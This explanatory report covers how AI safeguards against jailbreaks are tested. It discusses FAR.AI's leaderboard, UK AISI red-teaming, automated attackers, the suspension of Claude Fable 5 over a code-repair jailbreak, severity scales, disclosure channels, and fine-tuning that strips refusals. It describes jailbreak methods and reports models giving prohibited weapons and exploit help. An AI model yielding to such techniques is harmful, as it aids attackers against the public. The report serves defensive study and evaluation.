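Testers' access matters as much as their skill. An ordinary customer sees only an answer, a refusal or a block, which testers call black-box access. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some of the system's inner workings. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms a special connection that showed the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels during each attempt. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal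 policy guidance. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack one part at a time.

A tester with this much help learns why each attempt failed and can aim the next one better. This helps find faults, but it also means that six hours of a government expert's work isn't equivalent to six hours of a criminal's. Testers may also work without the threat of an account ban. A customer who sent thousands of rejected requests about exploits would probably attract a review, so a test with enforcement switched off leaves out much of the protection the account layer provides.

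The attacker should also be free to adapt to the defence, because the defender wants to know whether it still holds after the attacker has revised a prompt ten times.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Testers need to decide before they start whether a jailbreak succeeds if the model answers a forbidden question vaguely, or answers only one forbidden question out of fifty. Their choice can completely change the result. Most of the important tests look for universal jailbreaks, so they need a set of harmful requests, a way to grade the answers, and a minimum share of the requests that the jailbreak must unlock.

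Testers should send the system harmless requests too. SecureBio did this with GPT-6 Astra's full safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

Last, testers check whether the jailbroken model still works well, since an attacker who gets past every safeguard but receives a wrong answer has gained little. They can measure any loss in ability by giving the model tasks with checkable results, once with the jailbreak and once without.

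OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking off, almost as many as the ordinary model (83.6%), and 10.0% with blocking on. The safeguards therefore reduced the jailbroken model's success rate by about 88%, while the awkwardness of the jailbreak prompt barely reduced it.

Other jailbreaks, like the disguised attacks that Anthropic studied, reduce a model's capability more, but defenders shouldn't count on this loss. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, presumably because a stronger model can handle the disguise and still do the task well.

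### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and his co-authors work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. To compare companies under the same conditions, they tested each model through its ordinary API, as a customer would.

The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of them, because companies quickly block the exact wording of prompts that circulate, but the idea behind a prompt often still works. Some techniques carry the harmful request. Others add something around it, such as a persona or a fabricated earlier conversation, or change the form of the text. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

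The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Half had an obviously harmful purpose. The other half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, which matters because an attacker can leave the reason out. The researchers wrote the requests with a jailbroken copy of an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because closed models often refused to. Outside experts then reviewed the technical requests, and agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous methods overlap with ordinary industrial ones.

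Trying every combination on every request for four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers screened in stages. They first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the combinations that were left on all 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least three quarters of them. The first screen rejects few effective combinations, since one that truly works 75% of the time will pass it about 97% of the time.

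| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The average is the researchers' total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found, so the whole random search against Grok 4.5 cost roughly $3,700. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and confirms the best one on about a hundred requests. That cost is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The amounts vary considerably with the assumptions, but the models' ranking by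 cost never changed in the researchers' checks.

No random combination got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. The technical results show no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in that domain, even among the expert's combinations, while its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is misleading on this point, since it describes a $58 attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

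About 77% of the expert's hand-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly left out techniques that rarely help and reused the few that do. The two sets of attacks succeeded in much the same places, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. The hand-made set wasn't tuned to any one model, so someone who concentrated on Grok could probably do better.

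### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these public techniques can reliably get usable help from it with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers set the standard at a level that other companies had already met in commercial products, using methods those companies had described publicly. They recommend most of the layers described in earlier sections, and say companies should also test techniques in combination, because a model that resists each one alone may not resist three together.

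A buyer or regulator can learn a lot when a model fails the standard. If a stranger can break a model for $58 with ideas from a web forum, the developer has neglected a weakness that its competitors have fixed. A pass is much weaker evidence, as FAR.AI itself stresses, because the standard leaves out whole families of attack.

The announcement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This seems sensible for a minimum standard, provided nobody treats meeting it as proof that a system is safe. FAR.AI also argues that the weakest model matters most, since an attacker can try Grok if Claude refuses. That is a good argument for a common standard, but it is weaker for abilities that only the best-protected models have.

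### How much a clean result proves

If a share *r* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that *n* random draws include none is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 draws with no success, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

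This finding is real but limited. Even if 0.3% of the more than 100 million combinations worked, which is over 300,000, a search like FAR.AI's would still find none of them one time in twenty.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule, which is why it is identical for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It depends largely on how long the researchers searched. A search ten times as long that found nothing would produce a much higher figure for the same model.

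The grading also introduced errors. A response counted as a success only if all three automated graders passed it. The researchers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the graders rarely raised a false alarm (2.3%) but missed 23.6% of the real successes. They missed 20 out of 60 in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The graders may do better on the fuller answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did reach the bar. Still, the zeros in biology deserve less confidence than the zeros in cybersecurity.

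Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between companies. That seems right for a gap as wide as 63 to none. They checked whether the answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were accurate, so some of Grok's help may have been wrong.

The bigger limitation is that the 0.3% bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way from the same list. A little judgment in choosing attacks raised the success rate against Grok twelvefold in the 500 expert combinations. The researchers also fixed all 1,500 combinations in advance and did not revise them after seeing the model's reply. They left out methods that adapt to the target because these cost much more to run, but said that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. One of these methods is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the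 UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced in February 2026 and describes as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of human effort. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests that similar attackers would find fewer than one per 580 hours. But the rule again assumes that every hour is equally likely to succeed, and people who attack a system for weeks get better at it.

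### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The institute's red team instead asks how long it takes skilled people to break the system. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the team testing a model that the newspaper agreed not to name. When the model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a full recipe.

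According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, testers took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It got prohibited content on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. That is a harder test for a jailbreak than a list of chat questions, because a cyberattack needs the model to keep cooperating while it runs commands and reacts to the results.

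GPT-5.6 Sol had more safeguards, but the institute still jailbroke it, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve its scores on public hacking benchmarks, so the attackers seem to have had access to nearly all of its capabilities.

Safeguards have become harder to break. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary of the institute's first trends report, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the underlying change as ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which had still broken every system it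 tried.

The improvement is very uneven within a single model. Davies reports that biological misuse took about five hours to unlock and other harmful content took ten minutes, as one would expect if a company had built classifiers for biology and left the rest to the model's refusals. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097), so he credits the gains to engineering effort. FAR.AI's results fit this, since Grok and Gemini were leading models but their safeguards were easy to break.

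It isn't clear that the times have kept rising since then. The times for GPT-5.5 (six hours) and GPT-5.6 Sol ("often within hours") don't exceed the seven hours of 2025. The safeguards may have improved anyway, because the earlier figure may come from a different subject and because the testers have improved too. A team that has attacked one company's models for two years starts on a new model with techniques that took far longer than six hours to develop.

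### Why the two results differ

FAR.AI and the institute both tested GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber misuse, and got opposite results.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques | Experts who adapt to each failure |
| Access | Ordinary API | The monitor's chain of thought, exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Tasks | Chat questions, sometimes with one scripted follow-up | Also long tasks that the model carries out as an agent |
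| Timing | Days after release | Several rounds before release |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

Adaptation and access probably explain most of the gap. An expert who can read why the monitor flagged an attempt doesn't need to find one of the 0.3% by chance. Timing may matter too, since FAR.AI attacked the version OpenAI had repaired after the institute's reports. But fixing a particular jailbreak doesn't necessarily remove the weakness that made it possible.

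An expert who charged $1,000 an hour and needed six hours would cost $6,000, well under the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as the likely minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. That minimum is for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, which a capable attacker would not choose to do. An outsider would need longer than the institute did, because he would not see the classifier's labels.

Each test therefore suits a different purpose. FAR.AI's test is cheap enough to repeat on every new model, works without a company's cooperation, and allows a fair ranking of competitors. The institute's test is much better at finding what a determined group could do, but it depends on companies voluntarily giving access. That access varies between companies, so the test's hour counts are hard to compare.

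### Attacking by machine

Human experts are scarce, and a company may want to retest its safeguards after every change, so it can use programs for part of the work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used several automated methods, including search by mathematical optimisation and attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The search took the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which would cost about $1 million at $1.50 an hour.

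After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the best jailbreak from the million-dollar automated search solved none of the CyberGym tasks. That result covers only one attack. Within hours, the institute's staff found jailbreaks that appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, so the automated search did not replace human testers.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra more broadly by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations on them, and searching for new kinds. Earlier cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model has to turn known software flaws into attacks. The search for new kinds found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. A defender should expect this pattern, because the company has already trained against the known attacks.

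OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The four private firms that tested Astra had less information, though they learned which stage of the system had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the policies and still get useful answers from the model. Their result is therefore consistent with the weaknesses that OpenAI found itself.

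GPU hours are a poor way to compare testing effort. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra, but that counts only the computing used by the model under attack. The attackers have also become more efficient, so the same amount of computing now produces a harder test.

### Why fixed tests age

A benchmark for safeguards loses value faster than most because companies have good reason to fix the specific failures it finds. Once a company learns which prompts worked, it trains its model to refuse them and its classifiers to catch them. FAR.AI sent the affected companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could do this. The next model will probably do better against the same 1,500 combinations, but nobody outside the companies will know how much of the improvement carries over to attacks that weren't on the list.

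OpenAI has retired one fixed set of prompt injection attacks because it quickly stopped showing differences between models. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. But nearly 4% of the injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, still succeeded against the model before Astra.

A fixed test can also be unfair to older models if attackers wrote its prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI's high-risk biology prompts are one such set. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its classifiers, refused 5.8% of them, and Astra refused 97.3%. The gap was much wider than on the cybersecurity prompts.

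Old attacks are still useful for retesting new versions, but testers need fresh ones to learn whether a model resists attacks in general. FAR.AI can easily draw another 1,000 combinations from its 100 million, and it plans to extend the list and add adaptive methods. Its July ranking does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later.

Even when testers use fresh attacks, the results depend on the strategy they choose for the attacker. In a case study of tests for AI monitors that UK AISI published in November 2026, that choice alone could make claims of reliability misleading. A company that reports how often its safeguards held should therefore also report what the attackers knew, how long they had, and whether they could change their approach after a failure.

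## Judging and fixing a reported jailbreak

Testers and outsiders keep finding ways past even the best safeguards. Each time, the company has to decide how dangerous the jailbreak is, how fast to fix it, and whether to keep the model running in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that Anthropic's best public model went offline three days after its release.

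### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing, then tested whether they could get restricted cybersecurity help from the model. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), Fable refused to review flawed code for security problems but would repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to identify weaknesses. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

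Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday, June 11, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

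The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. US rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the country, so the ban applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reports that the return followed an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails and classifiers.

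### How dangerous was it?

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's side on X, saying that a partner both Anthropic and the government trusted had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

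This argument concerns the model behind the safeguards more than the answers Amazon got. An administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because none on the market had reached Mythos's level. If simple rewording exposed one gap in the safeguards within days, officials could reasonably worry that it might expose others. They reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but nobody has published evidence of this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

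Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It later gave the task to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone could already use it for this help, and no government can switch it off.

These results are good evidence that Amazon's findings gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself. The researchers used code with known flaws, and less capable models' success on those flaws doesn't show what Fable would have revealed about harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, argued that the behaviour wasn't a bypass, because repairing code and testing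 the repairs is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar work and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. That is a serious drawback, because a company that expects a shutdown after a bad report has a reason to withhold the next one.

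On the published evidence, the shutdown was out of proportion to what the researchers had shown. But at the time, Anthropic and the government had little shared basis for judging it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic described the evidence it had received as only "verbal". The two sides also had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is.

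### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

When Fable returned, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three groups. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the safety margin, which the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the company actually wants to block. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic usually rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

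Anthropic classified Amazon's jailbreak as minor and said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's model card, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic may have fixed that jailbreak or judged it too narrow to count as universal. Either way, people can easily disagree about which of the three labels fits a particular case.

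### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels: CJS-0 is informational, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 run from low to critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
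- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and stays confidential gets 0.

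The reviewer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The reviewer can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon, or if it became more dangerous when combined with other open problems.

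Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis make up for a low one on another. A modest gain that anyone can find and use may therefore end up at the same level as a large gain that only a few specialists can reach. That seems reasonable for setting priorities, but the two cases call for different responses, so a company should report the four scores as well as the total.

Anthropic says weaker models gave the same results as Amazon's jailbreak, so the jailbreak would score zero on capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though it was simple and soon became public. That rating matches the position Anthropic argued for in June. The reasoning behind the rule is still sound, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere does little to stop them, but an outsider should check whether the capability gain is zero.

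### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a great many other programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on vulnerable servers.

Suppose an attacker had jailbroken a capable model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to protect. Capability gain would be high, so the reviewer would score the other three axes. Even if the technique worked on nothing else and scored zero for breadth, the reviewer could raise the level because the output alone was so dangerous.

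Now suppose someone jailbreaks a current model and the model points out the same flaw in the same words. Security scanners already detect Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing. The reviewer gives zero for capability gain and stops at CJS-0. The rating changed only because defenders and attackers now have better tools.

Anthropic counts other publicly available AI models among the existing tools it compares a jailbreak against, and some of those models have weak safeguards. FAR.AI, the research group that ranked four leading models, could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for about $58. If attackers can easily get a type of help from one poorly protected model, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help elsewhere may score lower. The rating measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, so overall danger could rise even while ratings stay low.

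### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It has the same basic design as Anthropic's scale, with four components that each score from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each range:

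| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Roughly the cyberattack ability of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack work |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can automate an attack task with little effort |
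| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and reviewers combine them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most, because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

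Separating likelihood from severity helps companies judge results like the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. A jailbreak that depends on the institute's privileged access would score zero for ease of discovery, but its severity could be very high. A company could then treat the fix as urgent while considering it unlikely that criminals have the jailbreak.

Neither scale has a separate component for how long a jailbreak keeps working. CNAS proposes one called depth, which distinguishes a single exchange, a longer conversation and a long autonomous task. This seems worth adding because a technique that fails once the model starts running commands is far less useful for a real attack.

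The bug bounty programme 0DIN takes a quite different approach. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on four fractions: the share of AI vendors affected (*V*), the share of models affected (*M*), the share of subjects the technique works on (*S*), and the average quality of the answers (*Q*):

*score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3Q)*

Under 0DIN's formula, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak that works on every company's models scores higher than one that works on a single model, whereas Anthropic's and the Forum's scales can rate a jailbreak zero if the same help is widely available. 0DIN's score suits someone tracking how far a technique reaches across the industry, while the other two suit a company deciding which of its own problems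 to fix first.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Both scales cover only cybersecurity. A biological version would be harder to write, because biology has no equivalent of a security scanner to show what attackers can already do.

### How reports reach companies

Jassy told the government about Amazon's findings by phoning the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), many have nowhere to report it. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

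As of August, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and submit their findings to graders whose criteria they can't see. Anthropic's participants need its permission to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher whose technique works on several companies' models may therefore not be free to warn the other companies.

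Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks is much more open. The company launched it on HackerOne when Fable returned, and anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the shutdown, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous than cybersecurity ones.

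Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to the article. Google argued that such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix, and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, while SpaceXAI directed them to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

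Companies have good reason to want some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak before a fix would help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but think the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They also suspect that companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. The evidence for that motive is indirect, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unacknowledged. Their complaint about grading is stronger, because a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model by private rules has an obvious incentive to be lenient.

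They want companies to publish their criteria, accept reports all year, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has collected reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once, and give them a limited time to fix it before researchers could publish. CNAS proposes a similar role for the government, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack, test it on other companies' models, and rate it.

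The government has the expertise and legal authority for this, but after June a company might hesitate to report jailbreaks to people who could take its model offline. An independent body would probably receive more reports. Some sharing already happens. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats, and Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

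### What a fix achieves

To fix Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic trained an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in the report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that the model may very rarely still give information, but too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong both times.

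Even a 99% block rate relies on the threat of an account ban to deter repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who could keep repeating the technique would have an even chance of getting through within 69 attempts. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report. An attacker who knows that one gap existed can look for others nearby. CNAS argues that some gaps will always remain, because a classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from a limited set of examples, and the learned boundary is never exactly right.

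Companies can respond to a reported jailbreak by training on many variations of it, which also blocks similar attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite methods that need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and dispute Google's claim that fixes must take a long time. But broader fixes also block innocent requests more often, especially when the attack looks like ordinary work.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix Amazon's jailbreak and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that a classifier couldn't stop the technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, even though its own categories class such work as benign. Weaker models could do what the jailbreak got Fable to do, so the fix did little to hinder attackers and made Fable somewhat less useful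 to everyone who writes software with it.

The fix did allow the model to return, which mattered a great deal to Anthropic and its customers. Then in July, FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. That result is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but the search didn't test this fix, because Amazon's technique was never universal.

Fixing a universal jailbreak is much more useful, because the attacker loses help with every step at once and may need weeks to find a replacement. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

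A fix at one company doesn't protect other companies' models, which may have the same weakness, and attackers keep what they have already learned. CNAS therefore also lists responses outside the model, such as helping likely targets improve their security. If a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in widely used software, repairing the software protects its users no matter which model an attacker uses.

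## How fine-tuning through an API weakens safeguards

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 just by sending requests, which left the model unchanged, so Anthropic could fix it by improving a classifier. Fine-tuning through a company's own service changes the model itself and can weaken its refusals, whether or not the customer wants it to.

### What the customer buys

The customer collects examples that each pair a request with the answer the model should give. An insurer might pair letters from policyholders with the correct type of claim. The customer uploads them as a file, chooses a base model and starts a training job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes from several minutes to a few hours, and the customer then receives the name of a new model to use in its API requests.

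Fine-tuning through an API doesn't change the model other customers use. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) explains that Amazon trains a separate copy of the model that only that customer can use. Google Cloud can leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of extra weights, called an adapter, which it combines with the original when the customer sends a request.

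Fine-tuning saves businesses from paying to include the same examples and instructions in every prompt, and it lets them use far more examples than fit in a prompt. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the company's smallest model to moderate comments on internet forums raised accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the text processed per comment by 85%. According to Microsoft, the electronic signature company Docusign cut its cost per document by more than half with fine-tuned models and got results twice as fast.

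These savings made the services popular. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 to any customer in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI has been closing its service in stages since May 2026, but Google and Microsoft still offer theirs.

Companies mostly offer fine-tuning on models that are older or smaller than their best, which limits how much dangerous ability anyone could unlock this way. The newest OpenAI model listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is GPT-5, from August 2025, and only selected customers can tune it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example.

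### Why training can undo a refusal

In its basic form, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the customer's examples:

*loss = −log p(answer | request)*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the example's answer to the example's request. The formula has no term for refusing harmful requests. Unless the company adds something to protect the model's refusals, they survive only if the changes that improve the model's performance on the customer's task happen not to affect them.

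The company trains a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights after pretraining. Fine-tuning on a customer's examples adjusts the weights again, so it can undo that training.

### The 2023 experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 directly, since its weights were public. They sent each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share that got the worst grade.

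| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| First harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Second harmless public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset.)

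Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of those examples appeared in the 330 test requests, so the model had not simply memorised ten bad answers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that the training broadly removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour already present in the model.

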